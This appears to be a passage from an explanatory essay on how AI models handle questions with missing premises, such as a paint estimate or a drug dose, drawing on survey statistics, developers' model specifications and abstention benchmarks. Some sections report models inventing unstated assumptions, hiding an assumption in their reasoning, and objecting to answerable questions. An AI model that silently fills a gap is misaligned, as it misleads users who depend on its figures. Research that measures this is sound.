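Manski's alternative is to work out first what the data show with no assumption about the missing part. Suppose 70% of the people in a survey answer a question and 60% of those say yes. Then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the whole group have said yes. The other 30% of the group said nothing. If all of them would have said no, the true share is 42%, and if all of them would have said yes, it is 72%. In general, with a response rate r and a share s of yes answers among those who respond, the true share lies between

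r × s and r × s + (1 − r).

The range is always as wide as the share of people who did not respond. The usual headline figure of 60% is correct only if the people who did not respond would have answered like the rest. A larger sample doesn't narrow the range. Going from 700 respondents to 70,000 would cut the ordinary margin of error from 3.6 percentage points to about a third of a point, but the range would still run from 42% to 72%.

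If a single number is needed, the midpoint, 57%, is the safest because it can't be wrong by more than 15 points, while 60% could be wrong by 18. If we assume that between 40% and 80% of the people who didn't answer would have said yes, the range narrows to between 54% and 66%.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this method to a national poll by the New York Times and Siena College from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 (1.4%) responded. The table shows Donald Trump's share among voters who chose between Trump and Joe Biden.

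| Assumption about the people who did not respond | Trump's share |
|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as those who did | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| No assumption | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Trump's share among them is the same or up to 10 points lower | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

The margin in the first row covers only random sampling error. The margins in the other rows also include the largest bias that each row's assumption allows. With no assumption, we can learn almost nothing from the poll, and under the last assumption, Trump's clear lead becomes roughly a tie.

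Manski argues that the width of such ranges reflects what the data leave open, and that adding an assumption nobody believes doesn't change this. He therefore rejects the complaint that the ranges are too wide to be useful. He also wants statisticians to add assumptions they can defend and report how far each one narrows the range.

The method works well for surveys because a share must be between 0% and 100%. The wall area of a living room has no such upper limit, so to say "between 6 and 12 litres", a system has to assume that the walls measure between 30 and 60 square metres. A range for paint therefore needs a stated assumption, just as a single number does.

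### Two official rules

Organisations that publish many estimates have had to decide how much to say when they know little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) set out rules for this in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). Under these rules, authors should use the most informative wording that their knowledge supports. The note describes six levels of knowledge, and the last column of the table applies these levels to paint.

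| What the authors know | What they should report | Paint version |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | The factors it depends on, and how much evidence and agreement there is | "It depends on the walls, the paint and the number of coats." |
| Its sign, but not its size | The direction, and why the opposite is unlikely | "A strong change of colour will take more paint." |
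| Its order of magnitude | That, with any assumptions | "Around ten litres, not one or a hundred." |
| A range | The range, its assumptions and what sets its ends | "6 to 12 litres, for 30 to 60 square metres of wall." |
| The probability of an event or a range | The probability, with its assumptions | "There is a 75% chance that 9 litres is enough." |
| A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles | "25% for 6 litres, 50% for 9 and 25% for 12." |

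The note also defines some common words as probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, but authors may not use it to say that they don't know.

Under these rules, an author who can't give a range may still know the order of magnitude, so the choice is rarely between a number and nothing. But the note has no test for when the evidence is good enough to move from one level to the next. Authors have to judge that themselves and explain their judgement in the text.

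The US National Center for Health Statistics needed a rule that software could apply to thousands of percentages, often in tables with no room for margins of error. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out that rule. The center withholds a percentage if either the number of people it is based on or the effective sample size, which allows for the survey's design, is below 30. For the rest, it calculates a 95% confidence interval and checks its width, both in percentage points and relative to the estimate.

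| Width of the interval | Width relative to the estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points or more | Any | Withhold |
| More than 5 but less than 30 points | More than 130% | Withhold |
| More than 5 but less than 30 points | 130% or less | Publish |
| 5 points or less | Any | Publish |

An estimate of 50% with an interval from 36% to 64% passes because the interval is 28 points wide, which is only 56% of the estimate. An estimate of 5% with an interval from 2% to 10% fails because the interval, though only 8 points wide, is 160% of the estimate. NCHS's guide for analysts, *Reliability of Estimates*, explains that the rule uses both measures because relative width alone would be too strict for very small percentages and too lenient for large ones. A human reviews some cases, including those where nobody in the sample had the condition and those where the survey's design leaves fewer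 than 8 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval itself unreliable.

In its tables, NCHS prints an asterisk in place of a withheld percentage. Declining to give a number makes sense there because a bare "5%" would look as reliable as the figures around it. The center is more willing to print a rough number if a warning can go with it. When analysts examine each estimate individually, the standards let them publish one that fails, provided they justify it and tell readers that it falls short.

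The thresholds account only for sampling error. If the survey with 700 respondents and 60% yes answers used a simple random sample, its interval would be about 7 points wide and the figure would pass easily. Manski's range for the same survey is 30 points wide, so the figure would fail if the center applied its limit to that range. A chatbot with a similar rule could make the same mistake by reporting how precisely it knows the average room size when the user's room may be very different from the average.

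### How readers take imprecise figures

All this assumes that readers use ranges and warnings sensibly. In 1995 the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster published experiments on how people judge estimates of different precision. In one question, participants compared two estimates of US government spending on education in 1987, $18 billion to $20 billion and $20 billion to $40 billion. Most preferred the first, even though they were told that the true figure was $22.5 billion, which only the second range contained.

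Yaniv and Foster explained this as a trade between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people prefer the estimate with the lower value of

|t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

where t is the truth, m the middle of the range, g its width and α the weight a person gives to precision. The narrow range scores 1.75 + 0.69α and the wide one 0.38 + 3.00α, so anyone with an α above about 0.6 prefers the narrow one. This gives some support to the economist who said that clients need a point. It also means that a system trained to please its users could learn to give ranges that are too narrow (how to score ranges fairly is a separate problem).

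Readers who like narrow ranges may still trust a source that gives a wide one. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. They showed people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when words expressed the uncertainty. A numerical range had little effect on trust, which is a reason to write "6 to 12 litres" instead of "9 litres, though this is uncertain".

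Warnings often get lost when somebody passes a figure on. In May 2024 the New York Times published polls of six states for which its pollsters had tried to reach about 410,000 voters and interviewed 4,097. Dominitz and Manski point out that the headline was "Trump Leads in Five Key States", while the article mentioned the response rate of about 1% only briefly, near the end. A user who tells a partner that "we need 9 litres" will probably also leave out that the figure was based on an imaginary room.

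A rough number can also influence people who know that it is rough. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

People may give more weight to a number from a computer than to one from other people. In a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their guess. On average they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. At the first rate, a user who guessed that a job needed 14 litres of paint and then saw "about 9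 litres" would settle on 11.75 litres, which would be too little if the first guess was right.

This weakens the argument that users can always correct a stated assumption. A user who measures the walls and recalculates avoids the anchor, but one who adjusts the total by feel may not adjust it enough. The IPCC's guidance note warns its authors that their estimates may stay too close to earlier ones, and suggests that each author write down a judgement before the group discusses it. A chatbot could likewise ask for the user's own guess at the wall area before giving a number.

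Whether people heed a chatbot's caveats seems to depend on the wording. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answer began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

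Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

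## What do AI developers tell their models to do?

Companies that build chatbots write down how their models should handle unclear or incomplete requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this in its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training, not a description of how the models already behave.

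### Attempt an answer unless a mistake costs too much

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours (*Introducing the Model Spec*). By February 2025 the Spec had a rule called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Mowshowitz lists this rule as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec.

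In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience to the user of being asked a question. Before asking, a model should look for the missing fact in the conversation and with its tools. If it can't find the fact, it should normally attempt an answer, unless a mistake would do too much harm. This resembles the value-of-information calculation, except that the model has to judge the harm and the inconvenience for itself.

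For the paint question, the model should first check whether the user has given the room's size or uploaded a floor plan. If not, it can reply "about 9 litres, for 45 square metres of wall and two coats" and invite the user to correct the area. If the estimate is wrong, the worst likely result is a second trip to the shop.

If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child at 15 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the child's weight, however, the same rule favours asking for it. A 12-kilogram child needs 180 milligrams and a 20-kilogram child needs 300, so the larger child's dose is two-thirds more than the smaller child needs.

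OpenAI's examples include a question about colleges in Rochester and a request for a Valentine's card. Rochester could be in New York or Minnesota, so a list of colleges in one may be useless to someone asking about the other. The card request also leaves a lot open, such as the recipient's sense of humour, but no single card is the right one. The user can say what to change in a first draft, which is often easier than answering several questions beforehand. The paint question has a right answer, like the college question, but the user can easily correct a first attempt, as with the card.

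The May 2024 draft also ranked five possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A model should then answer confidently if it is more than 50% sure and give no answer if it is less than 50% sure, so hedging is never the best option. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead, hedging is best when the model is between 50% and 80% sure.

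It is also unclear where an estimate that states its assumptions belongs in this ranking, because "about 9 litres, for 45 square metres" is still true even if the user's walls measure 60 square metres.

### Two ways to get a dose wrong

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec separates misaligned goals from execution errors. A model has a misaligned goal if it misunderstands the task, for example if a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. In an execution error, the model understands the task but carries it out badly, for example by giving the wrong medication dose. OpenAI's remedies include avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

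A dose for a patient of unknown weight doesn't fit neatly into either category. The model may understand the parent's request and multiply 15 by 20 correctly, yet still give a dangerous dose because it made up the 20 for the patient's weight. The model has to detect that the weight has no source, because rechecking the multiplication or adding a general warning that the answer may be wrong won't help.

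### Who can change the default

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. The system, developer and user levels come next, followed by guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. A request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If the rule on assumptions is a guideline, as it was in February 2025, a user who writes "I'm in the shop, just give me a number" may have overridden part of it without mentioning it.

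Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can set stricter rules. A hospital could tell the model never to name a dose without the patient's weight, and users could not override this. A paint shop could tell it never to ask questions. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. But competition discourages only restrictions that customers notice. They would notice a chatbot that refuses to give a number, but probably not a paint shop's chatbot that always assumes a large room.

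OpenAI's August 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 includes a sample instruction for agents that shouldn't stop to confirm their assumptions with the user. The agent instead picks the most reasonable assumption, acts on it, and reports it when the work is done. This suits a programming task that is easy to redo, but not an agent that gives medicine, because a report afterwards comes too late to prevent harm.

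Some details of how the models work make the rule harder to follow:

- Some OpenAI models reason in a hidden chain of thought, which users see at most in summary. If a model writes "assume 45 square metres" there and "9 litres" in its reply, the user still gets a silent assumption.
- In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the model may no longer see the oldest messages, and the user may not know this. It could ask for a wall area that the user gave an hour ago, or estimate one that contradicts it.
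- When another company's software uses the model, the model can't tell whether a person will read the reply. The software may also expect a fixed format. If the order form has a single field for litres, there is nowhere to put the assumption.

### The 2026 versions

OpenAI updated the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which differ from missing ones. Suppose a user says that a litre of paint covers 30 square metres and asks how much two coats on 45 square metres will take. The user has given every figure needed to calculate an answer of 3 litres, but no ordinary wall paint covers that much per litre. A model that checks only for missing information would answer 3 litres without questioning the coverage figure.

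The August version also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". For the paint question, one such limit is whether the model can open the user's floor plan.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in the version of 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover the situation.

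These values can favour different replies. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, which favours saying that the 45 square metres is an assumption. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which could favour giving the formula. A user in a hurry may want only a number. One short reply can include the number, the assumption and the formula, but if a dozen facts were missing, the model would have to choose what to prioritise.

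The addition to OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to missing facts is a section called "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German trade site, explains how the section applies to earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one with changed bank details.

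The section also qualifies the older advice to search before asking. A model should not use context "merely because it is available", and it should consider whether the information is out of date or easy to misread. Suppose ChatGPT has stored a wall area of 45 square metres from a conversation two years ago, and the user has since moved house. If ChatGPT answers "9 litres, using the 45 square metres you gave me in 2024", the user can catch the mistake.

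Old context is more dangerous when the question is about a drug dose. If a child weighed 10 kilograms at the last check-up and weighs 12.5 now, the recorded weight gives a dose of 150 milligrams instead of 187.5. That dose is too low, but for an adult who has lost a lot of weight, the dose would be too high. A careful model would give the date of the record and ask for the current weight.

The model should also distinguish what the user said, such as "My living room is 5 by 4 metres", from what it inferred from other messages, such as "this user probably lives in a small flat". Inferred preferences can't override explicit instructions at the same level or above. If a paint shop tells the model always to state the wall area, the model should do so even for a customer who seems to like short answers.

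*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different readings where it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed. The new version warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. A model that silently assumes something about a room is doing the latter on a small scale.

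Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bank details example seems open to this criticism, because a sudden change of account is a common sign of fraud and almost anyone would check. It would be more useful to know what the agent should do about a bill that is 15% higher than usual.

Mowshowitz also regrets that the new list of risks merges misaligned goals and execution errors into "failures originating with GPT". The old categories had different remedies, so merging them may make it less clear when a model should ask and when it should check its work.

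In September 2025 OpenAI also added principles under which agents should prefer reversible actions, disclose irreversible ones and keep to the costs agreed with the user. An agent that orders custom-mixed paint, which shops often won't take back, therefore has more reason to ask for the wall area than a chatbot that only estimates how much to buy. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

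### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on general principles than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and be calibrated about its own confidence. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste hours, it should look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible.

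Anthropic has put a more specific rule in its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation in Anthropic's apps. In the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic told the model to do its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question in a reply. For the paint question, Claude would give an estimate, state the number of coats and the coverage it assumed, and then ask for the wall area.

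Claude can follow the prompt's instruction to answer first without naming a drug dose. It can tell the parent that the child needs 15 milligrams for each kilogram of body weight and ask what the child weighs. But the instruction has no exception for serious mistakes, so Claude has to draw on the constitution's broader guidance about avoiding harm to see that it shouldn't name a dose before it knows the weight. OpenAI mentions how serious a mistake would be in the rule itself.

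Google's developer documentation from late 2025 includes a template of instructions for agents that run on its Gemini 3 models. The template treats a missing optional detail as a low risk when the agent is only exploring, for example by running a search. The agent should then go ahead with the information it has, unless a later step needs the detail. For example, an agent could compare paint prices without knowing the wall area, but would need the area before placing an order. Unlike the Spec and the constitution, the template is a suggestion to developers, who can change it or leave it out.

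All three companies prefer a model that proceeds with the task to one that asks about every gap. They let the model decide how serious a possible mistake must be before it should stop and ask. They also set no limit on how many assumptions a reply should state. A reply that listed every assumption behind a paint estimate would make it hard to notice the 45 square metres, the assumption the user most needs to check.

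### Shorter replies with fewer caveats

Developers' other goals can conflict with these rules. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats. A second update that month cut teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…", which can also introduce a request for missing information, as in "If you want an exact figure, tell me the wall area". On 29 October, the same day as the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise for people using ChatGPT for free or on Go, a cheaper paid plan, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements.

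None of this forbids a model from stating an assumption, and "for 45 square metres" adds only four words. But if training rewards short replies without caveats, a model could learn to omit those words too. Another change from the same spring could make assumptions easier to correct. GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan of its work before it finishes, so a user who sees "assuming 45 square metres of wall" in the plan can correct the area before the model gives a number.

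## How often do models answer although a premise is missing?

The developers' rules help only if a model detects that a fact is missing. Researchers test this by taking problems with a definite answer, removing something the answer depends on, and counting how often a model answers anyway. The rate ranges from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and on what the researchers removed.

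### Making a question unanswerable

For *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) had two annotators edit school arithmetic problems by hand. An edited problem entered their test set, UMWP, only if three volunteers all agreed that it had no answer. In one problem, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the question is how many points the three have in total. If Eric has e points, the total is 4e + 8, but the problem doesn't give e.

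UMWP contains 2,600 unanswerable problems and 2,600 answerable ones. Only 32% of the unanswerable problems omit a key fact. Another 49% state one vaguely, for example by saying that Jack received "some" emails in the morning. Many of these are also missing a premise, which in Jack's case is the number of emails. The rest have other faults, such as asking about the profit on apples after describing a sale of oranges. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses nearly the same categories for a set of multistep problems, so a score on either set measures more than how models handle missing premises.

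*TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) uses a program to generate new price puzzles, so models can't have memorised them in training. In one puzzle, a burger costs $14. Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, so they cost $24. A sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs, so it costs $11. If the program leaves out the sentence that links eggs to burgers, nobody can work out the price of the sandwich. The program can also make the chain of facts longer and break it at different points.

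Kirichenko and colleagues removed much more. To make GSM8K-Abstain, they took problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and kept only the final question. The problem about James's sprints would become "How many total meters does he run a week?" Such a gap is easy to see because the reader doesn't even know who "he" is.

### Why each question needs a complete version

A model that called every question unanswerable would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions. Researchers therefore also give models complete problems, ideally the same ones before a premise was removed. These also show whether a model could have solved the problem with the premise included. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, solved only 7% of Ouyang's longest complete puzzles. It also answered 93% of the incomplete ones, perhaps because it could not follow the puzzles.

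That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that could solve most of the complete puzzles. Ouyang instructed every model to point out when a puzzle lacked information. Each figure in the table is based on 100 puzzles.

| Facts in the chain | GPT-4o: complete puzzles solved | GPT-4o: incomplete puzzles recognised | o3-mini: complete puzzles solved | o3-mini: incomplete puzzles recognised |
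|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 100% | 82% |
| 8 | 84% | 39% | 100% | 77% |

The ability to solve puzzles doesn't seem to ensure that a model will detect when one can't be solved. As the chain of facts grew from two to eight, GPT-4o became slightly worse at solving complete puzzles and much worse at detecting incomplete ones. The reasoning model o3-mini solved every complete puzzle but did worst on the shortest incomplete ones, where it tended to invent an assumption.

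Models also object to some complete puzzles, and these false alarms matter more in practice than in a test. With six facts in the chain, GPT-4o recognised 55% of the incomplete puzzles and wrongly called 3% of the complete ones unanswerable. If a test has equal numbers of both, about 95% of GPT-4o's objections are correct. But suppose only one real question in twenty lacks a premise. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o would then recognise about 28 of the 50 incomplete ones and object to about 28 of the 950 complete ones, so half of its objections would be wrong.

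### AbstentionBench

The broadest test is AbstentionBench, for which Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and built a collection of 20, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Only some of these questions lack a number. Others ask about unsolved problems, matters of opinion, recent events or things that never happened, such as George Orwell writing *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

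On average, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have. GPT-4o abstained on 69% and o1 on 66%. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained on 66%, 64% and 68%. On most datasets, nearly all the abstentions were appropriate, so the models' main fault was abstaining too rarely.

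These averages combine very different results from different datasets. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions about unknowable things, but almost never on some medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed everything about the patient.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. This means 24 percentage points, and it comes from two comparisons:

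- Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions. A version that had learned from the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek R1 abstained on 46%.
- Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71%, and s1.1, a version of it trained to reason, on 43%.

Both reasoning versions were 3 to 5 points more accurate on answerable questions. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but the drops are large, and a comparison of successive training stages in another family of models also shows a drop. But o1, also a reasoning model, scored close to GPT-4o, so reasoning training doesn't have to cause such a large drop.

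The model judge adds some uncertainty. Its 88% accuracy was measured on half of 300 hand-labelled replies, none of them to the maths and science questions that Kirichenko and colleagues adapted. The judge's input also included a label showing whether each question called for abstention, which could have influenced its verdicts.

AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention is a more serious limit on its use for choosing among the possible replies. A model that scored 66% might have asked for the missing fact every time it abstained, or never. It is also unclear how the judge would treat "About 9 litres, for 45 square metres of wall". The judge's instructions count a single answer "without any disclaimers" as a failure but don't specify whether a stated assumption is a disclaimer.

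### When only one number is missing

A reader can easily overlook a gap in an otherwise complete problem. Fan and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with problems of different difficulty. In the easiest word problems, they attached a question to the wrong story, so that a text about Paco's cookies ended with a question about how many pencils "she" has. They made 582 others by removing one number from a GSM8K problem. They counted a reply as an abstention only if the model pointed out the missing premise and then either declined to answer or asked for more information.

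The table shows how often some of the models abstained and how long their replies were in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Abstained: question from another problem | Abstained: one number removed | Tokens: complete problem | Tokens: one number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0% | 54.5% | 156 | 103 |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
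| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| s1.1 | 57.0% | 16.0% | 1,896 | 5,024 |

The four reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem was missing one number as when it was complete. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are not reasoning models, wrote slightly less when a number was missing. The two models that wrote the most abstained the least. DeepSeek R1 wrote 4,757 tokens on average for formulas with undefined letters, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and abstained on only 6% of them.

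Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle missing premises much better than reasoning models. This holds for most of the reasoning models they tested, but o1 abstained more often than any other model when one number was missing. Its abstention rate was 39 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1, which is also a reasoning model. How developers train a model to reason therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they do so.

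How often o1 abstains also depends heavily on what is missing. In AbstentionBench it abstained on 95% of the GSM8K questions stripped of all their context, compared with 55.7% when Fan and colleagues removed a single number. Part of the difference may come from AbstentionBench's looser definition of abstention. But if the sprint problem loses only the 60 metres, it still contains two numbers to multiply, so a model can start calculating before it needs the missing distance.

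Ouyang found a similar pattern by moving the break in the longest puzzles. GPT-4o answered over 60% of the puzzles with a break near the middle of the chain, which leaves usable facts on both sides, and fewer than half of those with a break near either end.

None of these figures measures how often a model invents a number without mentioning it. DeepSeek R1 failed to abstain on 83.5% of the problems with one number missing, but some of those replies may have stated an assumption or given a formula. In scoring UMWP, Sun and colleagues instead treated a formula with a variable as a sign that the model had recognised the gap. Under that rule, "4e + 8" would be a good answer to the question about Samanta's points.

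### How people compare

Finding a gap may take more work than solving a complete problem, in which case people should slow down too. To test this, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, recruited 126 people online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check.

The experiment used twelve school maths problems and twelve common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Half of the 24 questions were unanswerable. Each participant saw six. For each one, they clicked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed the answer or explained what was missing.

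People probably recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance would predict (96% probability). They were even better at recognising answerable ones, mainly in maths. They took about as long over both kinds. Answerable questions took an estimated 3% longer, though the data are compatible with anything from 13% less time to 21% more. There could be a small difference, but not one as large as the doubling or tripling that Fan and colleagues measured in the length of models' replies.

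Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. All of the models abstained less reliably than people, although they were told that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they found a gap. Their reasoning was probably longer on unanswerable questions, but the evidence was weaker than in the earlier study. The instruction to stop early may have reduced the difference.

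The comparison favours people in several ways. They chose between two buttons, one of which suggested that the question might have no answer, while the models had to raise the problem themselves in a free reply. The people also saw worked examples of both kinds of question and had a hint on the screen during every trial. The 43 people who failed the attention check might have overlooked more gaps than the rest. The researchers had also picked the 24 questions partly for how natural they sounded. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, and much larger models might have done better.

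Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with older models. Five volunteers judged 200 problems from UMWP and reached an F1 score of 93%, compared with 85% for GPT-4. An F1 score combines the share of unanswerable problems that someone identifies with the share of problems they call unanswerable that really are. For comparison, someone who called every problem in UMWP unanswerable would score 67%.

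People and models also seem to fail in different ways. When people answered an unanswerable question, they often relied on their own situation, for example by naming their own country's prime minister when the question didn't specify a country. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as by using a common figure for the number of students on a campus. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at only a limited number of replies, but estimating a missing number is the habit that leads a model to answer "9 litres" without mentioning its assumption.

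### Newer models

Some of these tests have become too easy. Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and reported in August 2026 that recent models could reliably solve school maths problems with one or more quantities removed if they could ask for the missing values. The researchers had to make the problems more complicated to find differences between models. On logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it.

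This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same models would notice a missing fact without a hint. The test let them choose between asking for a value and answering, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about paint gives no sign that anything is missing.

Results from conversations are less encouraging. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which models answer questions in conversation, using supplied texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.77 for answerable questions and 0.32 for underspecified ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 and 0.34. The competition's organisers had also found that models tended to pick one plausible reading of a question, even when instructed to ask for more information.

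Claude 4.5 Haiku did much better when the supplied texts contained no answer, saying that it didn't know in 79% of those cases. It was apparently better at reporting a lack of evidence than at detecting an unclear question. However, the competition had only 78 underspecified questions. It counted ambiguous and overly broad questions as underspecified, and few of the 78 were about quantities.

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might notice far more gaps, so the rates from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how newer models behave. The older results still show which kinds of gap are hard to notice and what a test can miss.

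### Do real users leave out the same facts?

A school problem normally contains every number needed to solve it. A pupil who can't find one will suspect a misprint or a trick, and it is reasonable for a model trained on thousands of such problems to treat a question as answerable. But real users mention what comes to mind, which may not include every number needed, and the paint question contains no numbers.

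In that respect the paint question resembles the GSM8K questions without context, which models handled well, with even the small Llama 3.1 8B abstaining on 91% of them. But "How many total meters does he run a week?" sounds like part of a longer problem, while "How many litres of paint do I need for my living room?" sounds complete. A model could do well on questions like the first and still not notice that the second is missing information.

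Nobody knows a typical value for Eric's points, so any total is a wild guess. But because living rooms have typical sizes, an estimate with a stated assumption can be more useful than abstention, though a test that rewards only abstention would count it as a failure. Even without a stated assumption, an answer is sometimes a good guess. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered about 60% to 70% of cases in one medical test from the incomplete initial information.

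Models may also fill a gap with a number from the original problem, since GSM8K is public and could be in their training data. In a similar case from AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues asked s1.1 how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or any speed. The model wrote in its reasoning that the ladder in the original problem might have been 5 metres long, tried several lengths, and finally chose one of the four multiple-choice answers. A question about someone's living room has no original version for the model to recall and no list of answers to choose from.

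Some questions in AbstentionBench look more like real omissions. One is "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which a basketball fan might type without naming the team. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 82% of questions with an unclear intention like this one, and on 69% of those whose supplied context lacked a fact. This model, at least, seems to detect an unclear "we" more easily than a missing fact in an otherwise detailed text.

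Real users can also supply facts gradually. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) built a test from 423 conversations, labelling 1,661 points in them by whether the model had enough information to answer. They report that models often answer too early. A single-question test can't detect this mistake because it leaves out the next message, where the user might have supplied the missing fact.

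Tong and colleagues warn that artificial gaps may not capture the messy, implicit omissions in real questions. A better test could start from real conversations in which a user later corrected an assumption or added a fact that changed the number. It would miss people who never noticed the assumption and bought 9 litres of paint, so researchers would also have to ask some users afterwards how much they actually needed.

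## Why do models answer when they have noticed the gap?

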